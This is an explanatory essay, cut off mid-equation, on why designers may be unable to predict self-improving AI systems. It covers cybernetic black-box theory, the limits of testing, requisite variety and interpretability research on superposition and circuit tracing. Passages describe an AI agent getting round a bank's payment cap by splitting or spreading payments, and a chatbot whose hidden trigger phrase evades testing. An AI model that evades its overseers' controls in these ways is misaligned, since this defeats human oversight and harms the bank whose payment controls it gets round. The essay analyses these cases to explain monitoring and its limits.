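# The black box problem in self-improving AI: why designers may be unable to predict what their systems do

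## What is the black box problem, and how does being opaque differ from being unpredictable?

A black box is a system that an observer studies through its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works inside. The phrase spread from American radar laboratories during the Second World War, where engineers housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later developed a theory of black boxes. In artificial intelligence, the phrase is now used as a complaint. Legge (2026), in an explainer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes the "black box problem" as most of the public encounters it, with people seeing what goes into an AI model and what comes out but not what happens in between. Legge's examples are decisions about loan applications, hospital beds and job interviews, where people who are given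 no reason may suspect that the decision is biased or wrong.

Designers of AI systems also want to predict what their system will do next. This is harder if the system can alter itself, because the version they tested last month may not be the version running today. Understanding a system is a separate problem from predicting its behaviour, though much writing on AI conflates the two.

### Networks, weights and scaffolds

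Most current AI systems are built on a neural network, a mathematical function made up of a very large number of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum (a common rule replaces negative numbers with zero). It then passes the result to later units. Changing the weights changes what the network computes, even if the connections between units stay the same. Large networks have billions of weights.

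Training sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. The designers start with random values, give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the one they wanted, and use calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error. A program makes those changes and repeats the process with each new example. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the first examples are passages of text and the desired output is the next word (strictly, a fragment of a word). The network produces a probability for every possible next word. To write a reply, an ordinary program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different replies.

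A language model on its own keeps nothing from one run to the next. To have it book a flight or repair a program, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools, and controls what runs when. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the resulting agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. Behaviour depends on both, so two agents with identical weights can act quite differently if one has a longer memory or permission to use a web browser.

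### What a self-improving system changes

A self-improving system changes its own scaffold, weights or training process, or designs its successor, to perform better. Ren and colleagues add that the change has to last. An agent that writes a new tool, saves it and uses it again next week counts if the tool helps, but a chatbot that uses a customer's name during one conversation doesn't, because it has altered only its temporary working state. The improvement is recursive when the revised system also takes part in the next round of revision, which is roughly how *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines the term.

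Examples of the first two kinds are easy to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of the variants, changes its scaffold. STaR changes a model's weights. The model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, then trains only on the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes both, along with ADAS, a modest example of designing a successor, which searches over designs for new agents written as code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) has a more ambitious category, "Auto Research", for systems that do AI research themselves by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and looking for better algorithms.

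The idea of machines that design more capable machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It does not require a single program that rewrites itself. A laboratory whose models help to build its next model could therefore qualify, although AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop.

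### A sealed thermostat and a one-line formula

Opacity is the lack of a usable account of how a system produces its outputs, even where someone can inspect every part. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two grades of it. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow it given enough time, but it has too many weights and connections, or its makers retrain it before anyone can finish the review. It is opaque in principle when no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand it. One of their examples is a system with authority to rewrite its own program during operation, so that nobody can say with certainty afterwards what code was running. (A complete log of the changes would seem to cure that particular case, so "in principle" may be too strong for it.)

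Unpredictability is the inability to forecast a stated feature of a system's behaviour. A system can be opaque or unpredictable without being both.

Suppose someone seals a thermostat in a steel case and gives it to a visitor who has never seen one. Every few minutes for two days, the visitor writes down the room temperature and whether the heating is running. The heating comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above 21. The visitor can't tell from these notes whether the case holds a bending strip of metal or a microchip, but can still correctly predict what the heating will do when the room next cools to 18 degrees.

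A system can also be fully transparent but hard to predict. An example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on. If a measurement error of one millionth changes the starting point to 0.300001, the two sequences still agree to within about a thousandth after ten steps. After twenty, the first is near 0.94 and the second near 0.03.

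We can see why by writing x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰, slightly more than a million, so an error of one in a million grows about as wide as the whole interval from 0 to 1. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely lets us predict only three or four more steps.

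May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, studied this family of rules as a model of animal populations and concluded that even with every parameter determined exactly, long-term prediction is "nevertheless impossible". This applies to individual values, but May gives their exact distribution for this version of the rule, with density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). From almost any starting value, about a fifth of the values lie above 0.9 and another fifth below 0.1, so someone who cannot predict the fortieth value can still give correct odds for it.

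All this gives some reason to doubt the common inference from opacity to unpredictability. Wood and Rebera hold that people can predict opaque systems less reliably and that particular behaviours are harder to rule out. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as two problems, but attributes the first to the black-box character of neural networks. Yet the same passage offers another cause, that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output. This also happens with 4x(1 − x), even though it is not a black box.

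Wood and Rebera have the stronger argument about ruling behaviours out. If the maker of the thermostat had added a timer that cuts the heating every 29 February, two days of notes would not reveal it, but a look at the circuit might. Their own example is a system that identifies threats for security services and flags an unarmed person. Users who do not know what leads the system to make such mistakes cannot restrict it to the conditions where it is safe. Opacity therefore limits prediction, because people cannot derive forecasts from the mechanism and have to rely on the record of past behaviour, which is a good guide in familiar conditions but may fail badly in new ones.

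### Five things to predict

To call a system unpredictable says rather little until someone specifies what they are trying to predict, and with what means. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds both into a definition. Let V be some measure of how good an outcome is (correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe), let H be the history available to the forecaster, and let F be a family of forecasting methods that fit within a budget of data and computing power. Unpredictability is then

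Q = min E[S(p̂(V | H), v)], with the minimum taken over every method p̂ in F,

where v is what in fact happens and S is a penalty for bad forecasts. In words, it is the average penalty of the best forecaster that the budget allows. A common choice for S is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, where lower is better. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives even a perfect forecaster a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and no amount of computing will bring that down.

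Under this definition, systems with the same average success can differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. The first system's results depend on how winding the road is, so a simple curve in that one variable predicts them well, and passengers can stay at home when the system is likely to fail. The results of the last two show no pattern that simple curves in road shape and fog can capture. Explaining a crash afterwards would not help their passengers much, because they needed the warning beforehand.

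A designer might try to predict five different things about an AI system. For example, a customer might ask the chatbot on a bank's website about the overdraft fee.

| Prediction target | The question for the bank | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | What exact words will this customer receive? | Poor, since chance plays a part in picking the words |
| The spread of outputs | In a thousand runs of the same question, how often does the chatbot offer to waive the fee? | Good, after enough trial runs |
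| Whether an outcome meets a condition | Will this reply state the correct fee? | Good for routine questions, worse for odd ones |
| Average performance | What share of next month's replies will be correct? | Good, as long as customers keep asking similar things |
| Properties of a successor | Will next year's model still decline to give tax advice? | Uncertain, because nobody can test it yet |

The bank can therefore know almost nothing about what the first row covers and a lot about what the fourth covers, for the same chatbot on the same day. Often it will not mind not knowing the first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes that the wording will be original, even surprising. The company does need to forecast whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product. Some forecasting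 is also possible for the last row. Developers try to estimate how well a model will score before they pay to train it, using its planned size, the amount of text and the computing power. But a test score is only one property of a successor, and being able to forecast it does not mean being able to answer the question about tax advice.

### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The weak form of the claim that designers cannot predict their AI systems is that some outputs will surprise them. This is hard to dispute, since a single surprising sentence from the bank's chatbot is enough to make it true, and originality is one reason people use generative AI.

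The strong form of the claim is that predictability falls as capability grows, and falls faster once systems improve themselves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for the first half in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which offers a proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human). He holds that the limitation is most pronounced in domains new to the system, but grants that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. That is a large concession, since four of the five targets do not require predicting the system's exact next move.

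Improvement does not always make an AI system's success harder to predict. As *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes, a system that always succeeds is perfectly predictable in that respect, and so is one that always fails. If a forecaster knows only the success rate p, the best expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error, is p(1 − p). This is about 0.05 at a success rate of 5%, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. A model that improves from 5% to 50% on a set of tasks therefore becomes harder to forecast on them, then easier again as it improves to 99%. The exact wording of its answers may become harder to predict throughout.

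Self-improvement makes a system hard to predict for a different reason. A record of past behaviour describes the version that produced it, and each change leaves the designers less sure how far the record still applies. How much this matters depends on what the system can become. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) contrasts an agent whose range of reachable programs is effectively fixed, so that its performance levels off predictably, with one whose range keeps expanding, which might lead to runaway improvement. An agent with permission to rewrite its scaffold can be of the second kind even if its weights are frozen, so frozen weights are less reassuring than developers sometimes assume.

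## How much can be learned about a system from its inputs and outputs alone?

Electrical engineers were working on this question before anyone used the term "black box". By the 1920s, some of them described a section of circuit entirely by the voltages at its terminals, regardless of what was inside. This approach helps anyone who has to judge a device without taking it apart. Ashby's example is a faulty secret bomb-sight in a sealed case. Someone has to decide whether to send it back for repair or scrap it, and can only feed it inputs and observe the outputs.

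Wiener came to the problem in the early 1940s, when he worked on an anti-aircraft device to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. He could not know the pilot's intentions, so he treated the pilot as a mechanism and extrapolated from the statistics of past movements. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he contrasted the black box with a white box, which somebody has built to a known plan. An engineer who cannot open a black box can try to build a white box that behaves the same way. If this works, the white box will predict the black box's outputs, though their internal structures may have nothing in common.

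The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge turned this into a general theory in 1963 and separated three problems. The prediction problem is to work out the output from the input and the way the box responds. The inverse problem is to work out the input from the output. The explanation problem is to work out what sort of box could have produced a given list of inputs and outputs. If a box squares numbers, it is easy to predict that an input of 3 will give 9, but an output of 9 could have come from 3 or −3. Explanation is harder still, because a multiplying circuit, a printed table of squares and a clerk with a pencil would all produce the same list. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that indefinitely many relay circuits can produce any given behaviour. A perfect record of inputs and outputs can therefore be enough to predict what a box will do but not to determine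 how it works.

### Ashby's procedure

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asks the reader to imagine a device that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter chooses which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch, then records what happens. If the experimenter knows nothing about the device, throwing a die to pick the next input is as good as any other plan. Ashby holds that everything the experimenter can learn about the device comes from rearranging this record.

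The next step is to check whether the box follows a determinate rule, meaning that the same input, applied when the box shows the same output, always leads to the same next output. One of Ashby's boxes has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. Seventeen readings give sixteen transitions, which are sorted below.

| Output now | Next output under α | Next output under β |
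|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | not observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

No two readings conflict. For instance, the experimenter applied α at f three times and got f each time. The table can therefore serve as the box's rule, and anyone can use it to predict what the box will do.

One cell is empty, and the experimenter cannot fill it. The box started at g and left at the first step, and none of the seven known transitions leads back to g. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible. One of his examples is an enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A more common one is an animal that learns, since no simple manipulation will return it to its untrained condition. A psychologist can get round this by starting again with another animal of the same species.

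Often the readings conflict, and the same input, applied when the system shows the same output, leads to different results on different days. One remedy is to look for a variable missing from the record. A chemist may find that an erratic reaction becomes regular once traces of chloride are taken into account. Another remedy is to look for regular averages, such as the share of roulette spins that land on red, instead of trying to predict each step.

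Sometimes an observer needs to know a system's past to explain its present behavior. Ashby describes visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes by. The behavior baffles the visitor until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months earlier. Someone who could observe the relevant part of the dog's brain could explain the cringing from its present condition, but the visitor can't observe it and has to use the accident as a substitute. Ashby concludes that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer, because we attribute memory to a system when we cannot see all of its present state.

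The same applies to an AI agent that saves notes between conversations. Suppose it gives a customer one answer on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. A developer who can read the notes may see why at once, but the customer would have to recall everything said on Monday. If the notes also depend on conversations with other people, even a complete record of the customer's own conversations will not be enough to explain the change.

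### Machines with an internal state

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who worked with Ashby at the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, named boxes with and without this kind of memory. Von Foerster (2003), in *Essays on Cybernetics*, calls a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input, whatever came before. One of his examples turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. Four trials are enough to learn everything it does, and the results will still hold however long the machine is left unused. He remarks that buyers want their cars to be trivial machines.

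A non-trivial machine has an internal state, which can change with each input and affects the response to the next one. Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, describes a small machine of von Foerster's that accepts the letters A, U, S and T and shows 0 or 1. A string of A's gives 0 every time and a string of U's gives 1 every time. Then S gives 1, but a second S gives 0. Each S switches the machine from one of two internal states to the other, and the responses to A and U also depend on the state, so the word USA produces either 111 or 000. An experimenter who stopped after the A's and U's would have taken the machine for a trivial one. The machine is deterministic. As Nizami points out, it consists of two fixed tables, one for the output and one for the next state, and each table on its own would be a trivial machine.

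Even a little internal state greatly increases the number of machines that a box might contain. With four inputs, four outputs and no internal state, a designer has to choose one of four outputs for each of four inputs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible machines. With four internal states there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of input and state. For each combination the designer chooses one of four outputs and one of four next states, so there are 16 options. The total is

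(4 × 4)^(4 × 4) = 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴,

or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. (This counts machines separately if they differ only in how we label their states. Merging them would divide the total by 24 at most.) Checking one candidate every microsecond would take nearly 600,000 years.

Von Foerster gives a much larger figure, about 10⁶²⁰, because he allows 256 internal states, one for each possible trivial machine, and counts only the ways of filling in the output table. That gives 4^(4 × 256) = 2²⁰⁴⁸, which is nearer 10⁶¹⁶. He also tells how Ashby built a box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and asked his graduate students to work out how it operated. They were still trying at six the next morning, "pale and green", and relaxed only when Ashby told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. Neither way of counting gives 10¹²⁶. The box may have been very simple. Stuart Umpleby, in a message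 reproduced in *Anecdotes* (rayison, 2013), recalls von Foerster describing an aluminium box with two switches and two lights, which would give four input settings and four patterns of light.

Von Foerster's conclusion that nobody can find out how such a machine works doesn't follow from the number of candidates, because an experimenter doesn't have to try them one by one. Each reading has four possible values and could at best rule out three-quarters of the remaining candidates, so 32 such readings would be enough to reduce 2⁶⁴ candidates to one. Real experiments take longer, because many readings repeat what the experimenter already knows and some states may be inaccessible, but they may still need far fewer than 10¹⁹ readings.

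*Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* shows that von Foerster's non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Enigma had an enormous number of possible settings, yet Polish and British codebreakers read much of its traffic. They had worked out the wiring and could often guess a phrase in the message, which let them rule out huge numbers of settings at a time. People have also tried to learn the behaviour of Ashby's box automatically. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes building a simple observer and controller for boxes of that type.

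Ashby recommended asking a smaller question when a box is too big to tabulate. An astronomer might ask what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do, but a complete answer would fill volumes with numerical tables. The astronomer probably wants to know whether the stars will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc, and can find that out without tracing a single star's path.

### What testing cannot settle

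The mathematician Edward Moore examined the limits of such experiments in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His sequential machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and input together determine the next state. Moore does not allow the experimenter to open the machine. In a passage quoted by Nizami, he compares the experimenter to a psychiatrist rather than a brain surgeon.

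Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. Suppose an experimenter applies a thousand inputs and writes down the thousand outputs. Some other machine could count its inputs, match the first machine exactly for the first thousand, and then do something different, so the record can't rule it out.

The counting machine does need extra internal states, though. Moore showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine, apart from differences that never affect its outputs, if the experimenter knows its maximum number of states and the machine can always get from any state to any other. What testing can establish therefore depends greatly on what can be assumed about the inside of the box. An AI agent has a maximum number of states because its weights and memory are finite, but knowing this is of little use when even 1,000 bits of memory allow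 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

Moore also showed that a test can destroy the information it was meant to obtain. His example is a machine with four states that outputs 1 in state q4 and 0 in states q1, q2 and q3. An experimenter sees a 0 and wants to know which of the three states the machine is in. An input of 0 sends both q1 and q3 to q4, and after that no test can reveal which of them the machine started from. An input of 1 sends both q1 and q2 to q3, after which those two starting states can't be told apart. The experimenter has to begin with one input or the other, so no single sequence of tests is guaranteed to identify the starting state.

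An experimenter with two copies of the machine in the same state can tell whether that state is q1, q2 or q3 by applying 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The copies show 1 and 0 respectively if the starting state was q1, 0 and 0 if it was q2, and 1 and 1 if it was q3. Developers of AI systems are better placed than someone with an enemy mine, since they can save an agent's weights, scaffold and memory and run a different test on each copy. However, they must copy everything that affects the next response. If an agent has stored notes on somebody else's server, those notes are part of its internal state, and restoring the saved copy will not restore them.

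Moore's analysis also covers machines that work like combination locks. A lock with ten symbols and six places has one million combinations. If it starts again after each wrong symbol, it needs only seven internal states, to track how many correct symbols it has received in a row. Yet someone who tries 10,000 different combinations has only a 1% chance of opening it. Even after 999,999 combinations have failed, the record is equally consistent with a working lock and a jammed one.

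The lock is hard to open by guessing because it gives no sign of partial success. If it clicked after each correct symbol, a burglar could find the symbols one at a time in at most 60 tries. Similarly, a rare behaviour is hardest to find if nothing in the ordinary outputs hints at it. A chatbot that turned abusive only after one particular six-word phrase could be like the silent lock, with thousands of possible words for each place instead of ten symbols. Testers might run it for years without meeting the phrase, whereas someone who knew it could produce the abuse on the first attempt.

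### Fitting a model to the record

In system identification, engineers build a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. They usually narrow the search by assuming that the system belongs to some manageable family, then use the records to find which member fits best.

A heated room makes a simple example. Let y be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside, and let u be 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. An engineer might assume that the temperature an hour later follows the rule

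y(next) = a·y + b·u,

where a is the share of the warmth that the room retains and b is what the heater adds. The engineer records y and u for a while and then chooses the values of a and b that make the squared errors of the model's predictions as small as possible.

This works only if the inputs vary enough. Suppose the heater has been on all day and the room has settled at 20 degrees above the outside temperature. Every reading then gives the same equation, 20 = 20a + b. The values a = 0.9 and b = 2 fit it perfectly, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 10. If someone turns off the heater, one model predicts that the room will be 18 degrees above the outside temperature after an hour, and the other predicts 10. A single reading at that point would distinguish the models, which a thousand more readings of the settled room could not do. This is one reason a long record can be a poor guide to unfamiliar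 conditions.

The system also has to stay the same during the measurements. If somebody opens a window at noon, the room may retain 70% of its warmth each hour instead of 90%. A model fitted to the whole day will probably give a value between the two, which is wrong for both the morning and the afternoon. Adaptive controllers can handle some such changes by updating the model as they run, but only if the room changes slowly enough for the new readings to be useful.

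Finally, the true system has to belong to the assumed family or be close to it. No values of a and b would represent the thermostat's 29 February timer, however well the model fitted the rest of the year.

### What a clean record is worth

Testers often want to know something more modest than the rule a system follows. They may only want a limit on how often it fails. If the system fails with probability p on each use, and the tests are independent, then the chance of N tests without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

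(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After N tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/N.

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, so a product used a million times could still fail 1,000 times. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. This is practical for a chatbot's answers to short questions, if a program can check them. For an agent that works for a day on each task, it would take more than 8,000 years of running time, although the developers could run many copies at once.

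The rule can be applied without knowing the mechanism, so it works for a black box, but the tests must resemble actual use. Someone who tries 3,000 random combinations on the six-place lock without opening it can be confident that random attempts will succeed less than once in 1,000 times. This is correct, since the true rate is one in a million, but it does not apply to a thief who has learned the combination. Many AI systems have users who search for inputs that make the systems fail, and an average over ordinary users is a poor guide to how often those people will succeed.

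The tests must also be run on the system that people will use. If an agent rewrites part of its scaffold after 3,000 clean tests, the count of clean tests goes back to zero, unless the developers have good reason to believe the change could not affect the behaviour they tested.

### How simple can a regulator be?

People don't necessarily need a full model of a black box to control it. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes what they do need. It is usually summarized as "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of different states that something can take.

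Suppose a regulator has R possible responses with which to protect some outcome from D possible disturbances. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances always produce different outcomes. Then there must be at least D/R different outcomes, whichever responses the regulator chooses. This is because the regulator assigns one of its R responses to each of the D disturbances, so it must use at least one response for D/R or more disturbances, and by assumption those disturbances all lead to different outcomes. With 25 disturbances and 5 responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 5. To hold the outcome at a single value, it would need 25 responses, and it would also have to find out which disturbance had occurred in order to choose the right response.

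Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of responses a regulator needs depends on how many disturbances affect the protected outcome, not on the total complexity of the system. A very complex system may produce few such disturbances, so the law does not imply that people cannot control an AI system more complex than they are. The molecules of air in a room have an astronomical number of possible arrangements, but a thermostat with two responses keeps the room between 19 and 21 degrees because almost all of those arrangements make no difference to the temperature.

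The assumption that different disturbances always produce different outcomes can also fail, sometimes by design. For example, a bank might let an AI agent propose payments and use a small program to block any above £10,000. The agent could arrive at a £50,000 payment in countless ways, through error or fraud, and the program would block it in every case without having to model the agent. In return, the bank has to accept that the program will also block some legitimate payments.

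This simple regulator works as long as the payments it blocks include the ones that matter. If the agent splits £50,000 into six smaller payments, they will all go through. To stop them, the program would have to keep a running total, and if the agent then spread the money over several accounts, the program would also have to identify which accounts belonged together. The law does then constrain the regulator, because it has to distinguish more cases each time the agent finds another way to move the money.

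## Why can designers not read a neural network's behaviour from its weights?

Ashby and Moore asked what an experimenter can learn without opening the box, but the designers of a neural network can open it. They can print every weight, replay any reply one multiplication at a time, and change a single number to see what happens. No neuroscientist has that sort of access to a brain. Yet *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

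The weights determine the probability of every possible next word, and designers can find those probabilities for any input by running the network. But each run covers only one input. Designers lack a shorter description that would cover the inputs nobody has run, and a list of weights doesn't give them one. Someone who read one weight per second would need more than 3,000 years to get through a model with 100 billion of them, and might then know that a particular weight is 0.0173 without knowing what it is for.

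### Secrecy, training and scale

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning. A bank may keep its scoring formula secret to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming it, and a regulator could fix that by ordering the bank to publish the formula. An applicant who couldn't read the published code could hire a programmer. Neither step would help much if the formula were a large neural network, because even the bank's own engineers could not explain why it rejected the applicant.

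Only this last kind of opacity affects designers. Much of what the public calls the black box problem may be ordinary secrecy, which is easier to fix.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys studied a similar problem in computer simulation, where scientists rely on calculations far too long for anyone to check by hand. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about the process that bears on whether to trust its result. The process is essentially opaque if no being of that person's kind could ever know all of this. Under this definition, opacity can vary between people and over time, so better tools can reduce it.

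The definition does not specify which facts about the process matter. An engineer who logs every multiplication behind a chatbot's reply knows, in a sense, all the steps, but still cannot tell from the log whether the chatbot looked up the overdraft fee or guessed it.

### What training selects for

A programmer who stores an overdraft fee in ordinary software gives it a name so that colleagues can find it later. Training a neural network does not label its weights in this way. It changes each weight according to the effect on the error, so a network that is easier to read has no advantage in training over another with the same error.

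Many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, many networks use units that replace negative sums with zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, changes every weight attached to the unit but not the network's outputs. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and all of them give the same behaviour. A single weight therefore has no meaning apart from the weights around it.

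Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, mostly examine activations, the numbers that a network's units produce for a particular input. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the activations represent, such as "this text is in French". If each unit responded to only one feature, a designer could label the units and read the features directly from their activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models. It attributes this largely to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, or separate numbers to store them in.

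### Three features in two numbers

A case small enough to work by hand has three features, French, cooking and computer code, and only two numbers in which to store them. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Elhage and colleagues show that if three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

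French = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87).

To store a text, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To recover a feature, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. A French text about football is stored as (1, 0). For French, the result is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. For cooking, it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which the network replaces with 0. Code also ends up as 0.

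| Features present | Stored pair | French, cooking and code as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone. If a text has two features, as a French recipe does, the network recovers each at half strength. If the recipe also contains computer code, the text has all three features and is indistinguishable from a text with none of them.

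How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. The triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015. A network that gave French and cooking a number each and left out code would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times larger. If each feature were present in half of all texts, the triangle's error would be the larger one, at 0.56 against 0.5. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks. When features were common, the networks stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, more of them shared the available dimensions. Features never shared dimensions in networks without the rule that removes negative numbers.

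A designer who watches only the first stored number sees 1 for French and −0.5 for both a recipe and a program. That number is involved in all three features, and the designer can't use it to tell the recipe from the program. The evidence for cooking is also split between the two numbers, with a quarter in the first and three-quarters in the second. A large network may have the same arrangement with thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of features.

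*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit can respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features can lie along the diagonals between two units' axes, so that each unit responds to both. A designer could rotate the axes by 45 degrees to give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in two units, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another.

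Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far their results apply to real networks. Their toy networks arranged features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and the researchers suspect some of this neatness comes from the simple set-up.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

To undo superposition, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. The training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many features at once. With enough stored pairs from the triangle, an autoencoder would probably find the three directions, because they would let it reconstruct nearly every pair using only one feature. Researchers must still label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the label they choose may be wrong or too narrow.

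These lists of features are not always stable. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and that a feature which controls behaviour on one kind of text may not control it on another. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results from using autoencoders on practical tasks and gave this research a lower priority.

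Even with a perfect list of features, designers would still need to know how the features affect one another. To study this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a more readable stand-in for the network. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process the information at each word. The researchers replaced the second kind with features trained to give the same results. For a small model with 18 layers, the stand-in's most likely next word matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

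To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms until the stand-in's output matches the original exactly. They then draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. It might have reached this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, which suggested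 two steps.

The researchers checked this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the two steps. But the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the memorised shortcut was there as well.

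Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanism, and that the published cases are a biased sample of what the model does. They also think their method would very likely miss a computation that matters for safety, so a designer who searches for dangerous behaviour and finds none has only weak evidence that the model is safe.

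Some of the gaps have since narrowed. The original graphs showed what information moved between words but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended them to cover attention. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups worked with Anthropic on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia has published.

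### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a method that does not depend on a learned list of features. Their Jacobian lens looks for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h be the activations at some layer and h_final the activations at the last layer, from which the model's next word follows directly. The researchers calculate

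J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

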